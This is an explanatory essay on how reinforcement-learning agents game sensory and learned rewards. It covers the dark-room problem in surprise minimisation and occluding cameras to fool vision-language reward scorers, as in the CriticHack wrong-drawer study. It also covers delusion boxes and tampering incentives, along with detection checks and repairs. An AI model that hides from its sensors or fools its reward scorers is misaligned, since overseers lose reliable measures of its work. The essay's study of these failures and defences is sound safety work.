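The derivation of SMiRL's reward assumes that the agent observes the whole state. This assumption can fail for a robot because, unlike an agent playing *Tetris*, it can look away from almost anything in its environment.

Suppose a camera over a busy basket shows one of eight views, all equally likely at each step, and covering the lens produces a ninth image, plain black. The model counts images and starts with one imaginary sighting of each, so at first every image has a probability of 1/9 and carries a penalty of 2.20. If the agent covers the lens at once, the second black image has a probability of 2/10 and a penalty of 1.61. The penalty falls to 0.59 for the tenth black image and 0.08 for the hundredth. With the lens open, the average penalty stays at about 2.1 per image, however long the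 agent watches.

Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the dark-room problem. It arose as an objection to the free-energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston that living things act and perceive to keep surprise low. The objection is that if animals did only that, they would find a dark corner and stay there, which they don't. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the question in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

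The information theorist Thornton poses a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often the agent has received each kind of data, the agent should block out all its senses. If surprise depends instead on how the agent interprets the world, a suitable interpretation can make any behaviour count as reducing surprise. Thornton illustrates this with robot camera operators at a football ground that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. One judges each image by its own statistics and never needs to move. Another expects texture everywhere, so it wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag and keeps watching it.

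Friston replies that the objection confuses two quantities. A dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensory input alone, but the principle concerns H(s | m), the average surprise relative to a model m, which includes the creature's body and its evolved expectations. A creature that expects a rich, changing world finds a dark room surprising and leaves, while cave animals expect the dark and stay.

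Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), doubt that this explains much. Hunger won't drive a pure surprise-minimiser out of a dark room, because growing hungrier there is perfectly predictable. If people leave because they predict that they don't linger in dark rooms, the same kind of answer would explain dancing, giving to charity or any other behaviour.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answer that some predictions are deep-set and optimistic, such as the expectation of adequate blood sugar even during a famine. Such a prediction resists the evidence, so the creature must make it come true by eating. Sun and Firestone object in a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, which brings back the desires the theory was supposed to replace. They also imagine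 a dark room with an intravenous drip and a thermostat, where every bodily expectation is met, and doubt that anyone would stay.

### Whether existing expectations help a machine

Friston's reply requires the agent to have expectations that time in the dark can't quickly undo. SMiRL's model has no such expectations because it learns entirely from what the agent has observed in the current episode. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) likewise argues that the reply relies on built-in preferences, and that a reward without preferences has no substitute for them.

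A designer can supply them by showing the model suitable images beforehand. In the camera example, suppose the model starts with 100 sightings of each of the eight views and none of the black image. The first black image then carries a penalty of 6.70, compared with 2.08 for an ordinary view. But if the model keeps learning, the black image becomes more probable than any single view after about a hundred steps in the dark. Ignoring discounting, an agent that stays in the dark for roughly 325 steps, or 16 seconds at the arm's pace, receives a smaller total penalty than one that keeps watching.

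If the designer freezes the model, every black image carries a penalty of 6.70 and covering the lens is never worthwhile. The reply then works, but the frozen model now describes what the designer wants the camera to show. Berseth and colleagues used a milder form of this when they seeded the *Tetris* model with a box or a checkerboard and the agent arranged its blocks to match. Sun and Firestone's complaint about smuggled desires is damaging to a theory of the mind, but for an engineer it only means that someone has to choose the images, and that an agent can earn the reward for matching them with a photograph in front of the lens.

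Experiments with language models suggest that rich expectations alone are weak protection against the dark room. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents on long tasks, with an added reward for correctly predicting their next observation. At every model size and every fixed reward weight tested, the agents ended up in a dark room they had created themselves. Only withdrawing the reward early, while it was still helping, avoided this. The models had learned a great deal about the world beforehand, but training on the reward could change what they expected as well as what they did.

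In another reply to Sun and Firestone, *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent minimising surprise over a long future must first reduce its uncertainty about the world, so the quantity it minimises includes a term that rewards gaining information. Sun and Firestone object that "long" could mean a day or a lifetime. An engineer can pick a number of steps, but it is harder to choose a reward that makes the agent act on what it finds out.

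### Certainty about the world instead of the image

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, in *Information is Power* (2021), base the reward on the hidden state of the world instead of the image. Their test case has an empty room and a busy room where particles drift. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and it can "tag" a particle in view to stop it permanently. The empty room is ideal if the reward depends on images, but a reward that depends on where the particles are gives the agent a reason to find and stop them, because it will then know their positions even when they are out of view.

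A learned model supplies the agent's belief $q_t(z)$, a probability for each possible hidden state z given all the images and actions so far. The program also keeps the average of these beliefs over the episode, $\bar{q}(z)$. That average is concentrated on a few states only if the agent is sure of the state and the state hardly changes. Two of the rewards in the paper use it:

$$r_t^{\text{niche}} = \sum_z q_t(z) \log \bar{q}(z), \qquad r_t^{\text{IC2}} = \sum_z q_t(z) \left[ \log \bar{q}(z) - \log q_t(z) \right]$$

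The niche reward applies SMiRL's formula to the agent's beliefs. IC2, short for "intrinsic control via information capture", adds a bonus when the agent's belief is uncertain, which Rhinehart and colleagues include to encourage exploration. They also tried a certainty reward, $\sum_z q_t \log q_t$, which is highest when the agent is sure of the current state, even if that state keeps changing.

Suppose that one particle moves at random among four positions, each of which gives a different image when it is in view. Once the beliefs have settled, the rewards per step are:

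| What the agent does | SMiRL on images | Certainty | Niche | IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the empty room, knowing a particle is moving somewhere | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Watches the moving particle | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Stops the particle and remembers where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the niche reward singles out stopping the particle. IC2's bonus exactly offsets the cost of steady ignorance, so on this arithmetic an agent that never looks does as well as one in full control. Yet IC2 did far better in the experiments, which used three training runs per reward and 50 test episodes for each run:

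| Reward | Particles stopped | Particles in view | Particles stopped, larger rooms | Monsters shot in a *Doom* arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 66% | 58% | 28.2 |
| Niche plus information gain | 92% | 94% | 67% | 0 |
| Niche | 50% | 46% | 0% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 1% | 0% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% | 55% | 26% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on images | 25% | 27% | 11% | 7.6 |
| Random actions | 61% | 28% | 27% | 14.2 |
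| Policy with privileged information | 98% | 91% | 89% | 28.0 |

With SMiRL on images, the agent often hid in the empty room and stopped fewer particles than random actions did. This is good evidence that the dark room is a practical problem for agents with cameras. Berseth and colleagues also tried SMiRL with a partial view, in a maze where enemies chase the agent. The agent learned to search for the doors to a safe room, though it needed an added bonus based on visit counts to get there. In the particle experiment, rewarding information gain brought the agent out of the empty room, as Seth and colleagues would predict, but it then watched the particles without stopping them. In the *Doom* arena, the same reward led the agent to keep a nearby monster centred in view, because the monster's random movements kept providing information.

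The certainty agent's behaviour is harder to explain, since looking should earn it more reward, yet it almost never looked. The learned model is a likely cause. If the model doesn't represent particles that are out of view, the agent is wrongly confident that the room is empty, and hiding is again rewarded. Rhinehart and colleagues recognise this danger, so they train a separate exploratory policy to visit places where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, and use its experience only to improve the model. An agent that rewards itself for certainty therefore needs something else to make it look around, at least while it is learning what exists.

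Robots that succeed in making their view predictable may also be dangerous. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, since a moving robot is a source of uncertainty. They also warn that a robot might trap or destroy living things around it.

### Predicting a different sensor

A simpler way to give the camera a reason to see is to make its images predict something else. Grimes, Modayil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Look by Self-Prediction*, train two networks together. A predictor v receives the camera image $o_t$ and estimates the return of another sensor on the robot, meaning the discounted sum of its future readings $y$. A second network moves the camera, and its reward is the predictor's error with a minus sign. With squared error, for instance, this would be

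$$r_t = -\left( v(o_t) - \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k y_{t+k} \right)^2$$

The camera's reward is highest at viewpoints that reveal what the sensor is about to register. The learned policies avoided occlusions and kept the chosen sensor at one place in the image, much as an eye centres what it examines. The policies were more precise when the camera had a sharper centre. The abstract of the 2023 journal version repeats the finding about framing but not the one about occlusions, so the framing result is firmer.

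A blocked lens has opposite effects under the two kinds of reward. Take the screen whose brightness is 0 or 20 at random, and a touch sensor whose return is also 0 or 20 but is obvious to anyone who can see the fingers. The reward is minus the squared error after long training:

| What the model must predict | Lens open | Lens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's own next image of the screen | −100 | 0 |
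| The touch sensor's return | 0 | −100 |

A designer who wants to reward predictability should therefore choose a target outside the camera's image. This protection works only if the agent cannot control the target. Grimes and colleagues' agent controls only the camera. If it also controlled the arm, it could recreate the dark room problem by keeping the fingers still. The touch sensor would then always read zero, and the predictor would be right even with the lens covered. An agent that controlled all its inputs could shut itself in a delusion box and predict them perfectly.

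One possible safeguard is to train a second predictor that doesn't receive the image, and to reward the camera only for how much the image reduces the error. Keeping the hand still would then earn no reward, because both predictors would be right. Another is to choose a target that the agent can't meet by staying idle. *Eye, Robot* (2025) rewards a robot's gaze when the hand's predicted actions are correct, so a view is valuable only if it helps the hand do its task.

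## Using a learned model to score camera images

Many tasks have no sensor that registers success, but a person watching the camera footage can usually tell whether the robot has succeeded. A designer can train a model to make the same judgement from the images and use its output as the reward. The agent can then raise its reward by producing any images that the model scores highly, even if it hasn't completed the task.

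OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from joint work with DeepMind. People compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A program fitted a reward function to their choices, trained the agent on it and then showed people new pairs. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But when the goal was to grasp an object, the agent learned to hold its simulated hand between the camera and the object without gripping it. This looked like a grasp on video because the people judging the clips had no good way to see depth. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

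Krakovna and colleagues attribute the trick to inaccurate human feedback, and add that a learned reward can fail because it generalises poorly. Vision-language models now often replace the human judge. They can misjudge depth as people did, and can also misread a scene that the camera shows clearly.

### How a model turns images into a reward

The simplest method compares an image with a sentence. One network turns the camera frame into a list of numbers x, and another turns a description of success into a list e of the same length. Training on captioned images has taught the two networks to give matching pictures and sentences similar lists. If both lists are scaled to length 1, their similarity is

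$$x \cdot e = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert x - e \rVert^2$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, use a refined version that also needs a baseline sentence, such as "a robot gripper and a red cube on a table". With d as the difference between the goal sentence's list and the baseline's, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert (x - e) P \rVert^2, \qquad P = \alpha \frac{d d^\top}{\lVert d \rVert^2} + (1 - \alpha) I$$

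With α set to 0.9, a mismatch between image and goal counts in full along the direction from "no progress" to "success". In any other direction, its length shrinks to a tenth, and because the formula squares that length, its effect on the reward shrinks to a hundredth. This should reduce the influence of things like lighting and background.

If the model scores each image against a single sentence describing the finished task, the reward barely changes for most of an attempt, because moving a distant gripper slightly closer to a cube hardly makes the image look more like a gripper lifting it. Ateş and colleagues therefore split the task into approaching, aligning and grasping, with a sentence for each. A simulated arm trained this way succeeded in about 98% of attempts, while one trained with a single sentence never succeeded. Training still used information from the simulator, which gave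 a bonus reward for actual success. The distance between gripper and cube also provided the labels from which the agent first learned to switch sentences.

Other models grade an attempt. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward, which takes a video and an instruction and outputs a whole number from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means the final state satisfies every requirement. In simulated tests, agents learned faster from models that scored progress than from models that gave a yes-or-no judgement.

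A model can also output a probability of success. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, used one called Robometer, which receives eight frames from an attempt and estimates the chance of success at each. The reward is the estimate for the last frame. They also turned RoboReward's grades into a smoother reward by taking the expected grade and rescaling it from 0 to 1. For example, if the model gives a 60% chance to a grade of 5 and a 40% chance to a grade of 2, the expected grade is 3.8 and the reward is (3.8 − 1)/4, or 0.7.

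### False scores on real robots

Most collections of robot videos show successes, so they contain few failures for a model to learn from. Lee and colleagues created failure examples from videos of successes, either by changing the instruction so that the robot appeared to have done the wrong thing, or by cutting the video short so that the robot appeared not to have finished. With some real failures added, this gave 45,072 training examples.

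They then compared 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose grades people had checked. The larger version of RoboReward did best, with an average error of 0.665 grades. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, came eleventh with 0.906. Both models then supplied the reward for a real robot arm learning two tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
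|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Lee and colleagues document three of Gemini's false scores. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed. When asked about that video, it described the fingers closing around the handle and dragging the box. It gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer, and 5 out of 5 to one in which the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence. A false 5 can reinforce the wrong behaviour, and a false 2 weakens the signal from a real success.

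In three simulated tasks, more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This suggests that a designer can choose a model by its accuracy on stored attempts. However, the average error does not show which failures score highly, and training is likely to make those failures more common.

### Training a robot to open the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues built CriticHack to test for such failures. A simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it is already partly open. If the arm fails at its task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The simulator records the position of every drawer, which provides a held-out measure because the learned reward models receive only camera frames.

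The initial policy had learned from demonstrations, without any reward. It opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained copies of it on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts in each training run. The control reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs each for Robometer and the control and three runs for each of the other rewards.

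| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last increase, 1.6 points, is well within the margin of error, so only true completion raised success. The task, starting policy and training method were the same throughout, so the difference came from the reward. Three more runs of Robometer and the control gave the same pattern.

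The published recipe penalizes the agent for each step, rewards it for predicted progress, and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. On drawer attempts from a related experiment, the probability passed this threshold in 89% of failures involving the wrong object but only 73% of successes.

The effect also appeared on a real arm and cabinet, where Luo and colleagues ran the simulator-trained policies without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The success rate rose from 10.8% for the initial policy to 17.5% after training on Robometer and 20.0% after training on true completion. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion. That 14.2-point difference is clear, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points.

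The success rate rose in every case, so a designer who watched only that number would have missed the wrong-object failures. Results from a second starting policy, with a different drawer layout, help explain why. When Luo and colleagues compared the same test scenes before and after training on Robometer, 302 ordinary failures had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures. Few successes had become wrong-object failures, so these failures did little to lower the success rate.

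### Why Robometer looked accurate

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and random scores get 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer got 0.850, but it got 0.539, close to chance, when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

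The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the initial policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, mostly attempts in which the arm achieved little. Robometer separated successes from these other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so

$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success. Scores for the second starting policy came closer to this extreme. Across 20,992 attempts by that policy and its trained versions, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but between successes and wrong-object failures it was 0.372, worse than chance. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 failed by opening the wrong drawer.

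To test how instructions affected Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues gave it the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every score fell to nearly zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one, at 0.747 against 0.602. Robometer's scores evidently depended on the kind of task, but not on which drawer the instruction meant. RoboReward also scored the middle drawer higher under that instruction, though only by 4.91 to 4.83 on its five-point scale.

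RoboReward's weakness is surprising because it was trained on videos with altered instructions. Part of the reason may be how Lee and colleagues generated those instructions. For grades 3 and 4, they told the language model writing the instructions to keep the same target object and not switch to another instance, such as a different cabinet door. Instructions for the lowest grade could name another object, but those examples may rarely have required RoboReward to tell two similar objects apart.

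### Which outcomes training makes more common

A simple formula explains how success and wrong-object failures can rise together. Training methods often limit how far the policy may move from its starting point. In an idealised version, the program chooses a new probability π(τ) for each possible attempt τ, given the initial probability π₀(τ). It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away:

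$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \, r(\tau) - \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best choice of π, moving a little probability from one attempt to another gains nothing, so the derivative must be the same for every attempt:

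$$r(\tau) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta = \text{constant}$$

Solving for the new probability gives

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau) \, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Each attempt's new share is therefore proportional to its old share times exp(r/β). A larger 1/β means that training pushes harder towards reward.

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. As a simplification, suppose that every attempt gets the average score for its kind. At 1/β = 1, the three weights are

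$$0.172 \, e^{0.64} = 0.326, \qquad 0.141 \, e^{0.61} = 0.259, \qquad 0.687 \, e^{0.18} = 0.823$$

Dividing each by their total, 1.408, gives about 23% success and 18% wrong-object failures. The table extends the calculation to stronger training.

| 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 18.4% | 58.4% |
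| 2 | 29.7% | 23.0% | 47.3% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Training makes both successes and wrong-object failures more common here, even though successes score higher, because both replace the low-scoring failures. When training changes the agent's behavior only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, and less common if it is below. Wrong-object failures score 0.29 above that average, almost as much as successes do. A designer who checks only that successes score highest would miss the increase in wrong-object failures.

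Luo and colleagues applied the formula to the individual scores and chose β to match the reward gain that training had achieved. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Over eight training runs, the actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2. An exact match would have been surprising, because the formula can only change how often the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training also produces new ones.

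Very strong training leads an agent to produce mostly the outcome that most often gets the very highest scores. Luo and colleagues saw this in an experiment where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that a frozen policy turned into movements. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that an ordinary check of the success rate would catch.

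Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 restricted runs. Some of the 20 used LIV, a model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. LIV increased wrong-object failures in all four runs of a cube-stacking task, when the wrong cube was blue, but in none of its six runs on the drawers.

### A check before training

Because the formula needs only the initial policy's attempts, a designer can apply it before any training. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

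1. Run the initial policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

A wrong-object failure is compared with the attempts the policy could produce instead. In the drawer task, these include all attempts. In the stacking task, the arm must put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a similar cube, the decoy, lies nearby. The initial policy picks a cube mainly by its position, so the alternative to stacking the decoy is stacking the red cube, and those two outcomes are compared.

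Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. With a nearly identical decoy in that position, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer would make decoy stacks more common, and their share rose from 20% to 69%. Training on true success eliminated them. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52. They predicted that decoy stacks would not increase this time, and training on Robometer reduced their share from 18% to zero.

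A third arrangement mixed scenes containing the near-red decoy with scenes containing a blue one. The policy chooses the same position whichever colour the decoy is, so the prediction had to pool Robometer's preferences across both colours. The prediction was again no increase in decoy stacks, and they again fell from 18% to zero.

Luo and colleagues ran the check alongside full training in nine studies, and it gave the right answer in all of them. They made seven of the predictions in advance. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, while a training run takes 5,040. Without a simulator to supply the labels, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. On the real cabinet, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged it there too.

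The check's main limitation is that it covers only failures that the designer chose to label in advance and that the initial policy already commits. If the agent learns a new trick during training, such as hiding an object behind its gripper, the check has no example of it. The designer therefore still needs a held-out measure during training.

### Repairing the score by re-rendering

If the check flags a reward, gentler training only slows the damage. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting one score from the other after scoring each video under the right and the wrong instruction, but the difference ranked failures involving the wrong object above successes.

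Their successful repair removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the program restores the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders the frame again. In the new frames, an attempt that opened only the upper drawer appears to have opened nothing. Robometer then scores these frames with the original instruction.

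This change lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average score for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same results as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real cabinet, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, less than half the rate for the original Robometer policies.

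Two controls did not help. The first rendered the scene again without moving anything back. The second used a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. In 85 of its 88 successes, the initial policy had moved another drawer at least that far, so the rule left almost every success unrewarded, and training on it reduced successes to 25.

Re-rendering needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore a scene and move single objects, which a robot training in a real kitchen doesn't have. One alternative is to use labels. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts to recognise success. When training began from the second starting policy, using this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. However, the classifier works for only one task, while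 a general reward model is appealing because it should work for many.

### Tricks that depend on the camera's view

The upper drawer is visibly open, so a better model could score the same frames correctly. The simulated hand from 2017 is a different problem, because the agent had arranged the view so that the image no longer showed what mattered. Re-rendering would not correct this because it leaves the robot where it was, so a gripper that hides an object in the original frames still hides it in the new ones.

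A designer can tell these problems apart by showing the frames to a careful person. If the person can see the failure, the designer needs a better model or better training data. If not, they need another view or another sensor. Some cases are borderline. For example, Lee and colleagues describe the toy monkey as "obviously hovering" in one place and call the final frame "ambiguous" in another.

A 2025 student project at Stanford reproduced the 2017 trick with a vision-language model as the judge. A simulated gripper had to reach a red target, and Google's Gemma 3 scored its progress using images from one camera. Before training, the students compared the scores with the true distances. When the gripper and target were equally far from the camera, scores tended to rise as the two got closer together, with a correlation of 0.6. When one was in front of the other, the correlation was −0.2, so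 the score was useless as a measure of distance. After training, more than 80% of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight. The gripper lined up with the target in the image but reached it in only 7% of attempts.

The students then varied the camera angle during training, using a front view in half the parallel simulations and a side view in the other half. A gripper 10 centimetres in front of the target can cover it in the front view, but the side view shows an obvious gap. With both views, the clustering along the line of sight disappeared and success rose to 41%. The students warn that this fix is specific to their set-up and probably won't work in many other cases. They believe it would be easy to construct tasks in which an agent could still fool the model. They also had time for only a few training runs.

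Another option is to score each moment from several cameras. Ateş and colleagues average the scores from six fixed cameras, mainly because the gripper often hides the cube from one of them. The average was smoother than the score from any single camera, but they did not test an agent that deliberately blocked views.

Averaging the views' scores would weaken such a trick but still reward it. Suppose all six views score 0.4 and the arm can raise one of them to 1.0 by blocking it, which raises the average to 0.5. Real progress that raises every view by 0.05 brings the average only to 0.45, so the trick increases the reward by twice as much. Taking the median would keep one or two misleading views from raising the reward, much as requiring agreement between two cameras protects a colour-based reward, but it would also ignore real progress that only one or two cameras can see.

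A designer might also want to know when a score is unreliable. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a small model that gives one score s to a pair of camera images and an instruction. It learned by comparing moments from 24 simulated tasks and predicting which had the higher true reward. The difference between two scores therefore translates into a probability that moment A is better than moment B:

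$$p(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)/\tau}}$$

With the scale τ set to 1, a difference of 3 gives a probability of 95%, and a difference of 0.1 gives 52%, which is little better than a guess. Krack and colleagues adjusted τ on one set of attempts and tested the probabilities on another. The probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a more flexible adjustment reduced this error to 0.1 points. A designer could use these probabilities to withhold reward when they are too close to 50% to indicate whether the scene has improved, as may happen when something blocks the view.

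This protects against doubtful scores, but if a hidden object makes the scene look like a success, the score may still be high, and the formula will assign it high confidence. The test attempts came from scripted experts and random movements, so none came from an agent searching for images that the model misjudges. Such probabilities also don't establish whether someone has tampered with the cameras, which requires separate tests.

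Krack and colleagues point out that their model can assign the same reward to identical images even when the hidden part of the scene differs, and that no amount of training on single moments can change this. They suggest giving the model a memory or the whole history of an attempt, so that it could take into account that a block was still on the table just before the gripper covered it.

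## Removing the agent's reason to alter its sensors

Extra cameras and better scorers make a false image harder to produce, but an agent that succeeds still gets the reward. Other work, mostly theoretical, tries to define the agent's objective so that the agent gains nothing by altering its sensors. This matters most for agents that plan their actions.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), introduced the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a short program $d_t$, which the box runs on whatever the world sends:

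$$o_t = d_t\left(o_t^{\text{world}}\right)$$

At first, the program passes everything through unchanged. In the example of the arm and basket, the box would be a small screen fixed over each camera lens. The arm's computer could show the real scene or any other picture on these screens.

Ring and Orseau's agents are idealised. They consider every world that a computer program could describe, rule out those that contradict their experience, and plan perfectly with the rest. No real computer can do this, but the assumption shows where an objective leads when ability sets no limit. The argument covers four agents:

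| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Future reward, which arrives as part of the observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | Yes, to display the shortest sequence that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to display something predictable |
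| Knowledge-seeking | What it will have learned about the world by some distant time | Not consistently |

The prediction-seeker ends up in the dark room. The goal-seeker will use the box on very little evidence that it works, because the value of reaching its goal halves with every step. Suppose reaching the goal without the box takes 10 steps, and the box could display a convincing sequence in 3. If the box works with probability P, using it is worth at least P × 2⁻³, while reaching the goal without it is worth 2⁻¹⁰. The agent prefers the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

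The agents also differ in what they lose by using the box. The reward-seeker overwrites only the reward and can still observe the world, whereas the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the images themselves, so they can no longer see it. An agent with a sensory reward also loses its view of the world by tampering if it steers by the same camera that supplies its reward. Everitt and colleagues note in their 2021 paper on reward tampering that this somewhat weakens the incentive to tamper, because the agent may need the information. If a separate camera is used only for the reward, the incentive is not weakened in this way, because the agent loses nothing by blinding that camera.

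Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent in the box already receives the maximum reward, so it only has to protect the program that collects that reward. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent built only to survive.

### Why a knowledge-seeker has reason to stay out

Suppose eight worlds are equally likely and each contains a delusion box. Each informative look at the real world rules out half of the remaining worlds, so three looks leave one. Inside the box, the agent observes only what its own program displays. That display is equally likely in all eight worlds, so seeing it rules out none of them. The agent may switch the box on to find out what it does, but after that it learns nothing more from the box.

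Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't fully prove it. Their argument is for an agent that already knows its world, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The conclusion also depends on what counts as knowledge. The 2015 paper *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* distinguishes two versions.

According to that paper, an entropy-seeking agent, the kind in Ring and Orseau's argument, seeks the observations it can least predict, so noise distracts it. An information-seeking agent seeks observations that it expects to change its beliefs about which world it is in. A fair coin gives the first agent one bit per toss indefinitely, but gives the second nothing once it knows that the coin is fair. If the box could draw random numbers, it would become a noisy TV, and the entropy-seeking agent would have a reason to stay inside. Neither agent is rewarded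 for lifting a block, so the information-seeking objective protects the sensors but gives the agent no reason to do the task.

### When a reward-seeker switches the box on

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates Ring and Orseau's case against the reward-seeker as two bounds. Rewards run from 0 to 1, P is the agent's probability that a working box exists, and r is its average reward from honest work if one does. Using the box gives a reward of 1 if it works and may give nothing otherwise. For honest work, the argument generously allows a reward of 1 if there is no box:

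$$V_{\text{box}} \ge P, \qquad V_{\text{honest}} \le rP + (1 - P)$$

The agent is certain to prefer the box once the first bound exceeds the second:

$$P > rP + 1 - P \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(2 - r) > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. It is 0.5 for an agent that gets no reward from the task and 0.91 for one that averages 0.9. Doing well at the task raises the threshold, but it stays below 1 as long as the box gives more reward than the task, and exploring can push P arbitrarily close to 1.

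The real switching point can be much lower, because the bounds compare using the box with never using it. Suppose that the agent has 1,000 steps left, earns 0.6 per step honestly, and can try the box for one step before deciding. A failed test costs 0.6, while a successful one leads to a total of 1,000 instead of 600. The test is worthwhile if

$$1000P + 599.4(1 - P) > 600$$

which holds once P exceeds about 0.0015. An agent that can experiment cheaply therefore needs hardly any prior suspicion that tampering would work.

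### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard's remedy is to calculate the agent's utility (its measure of how good an outcome is) in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. Their owner uses a mental picture of the house to judge whether they are content, and would gain nothing by looking at a photograph of happy dogs.

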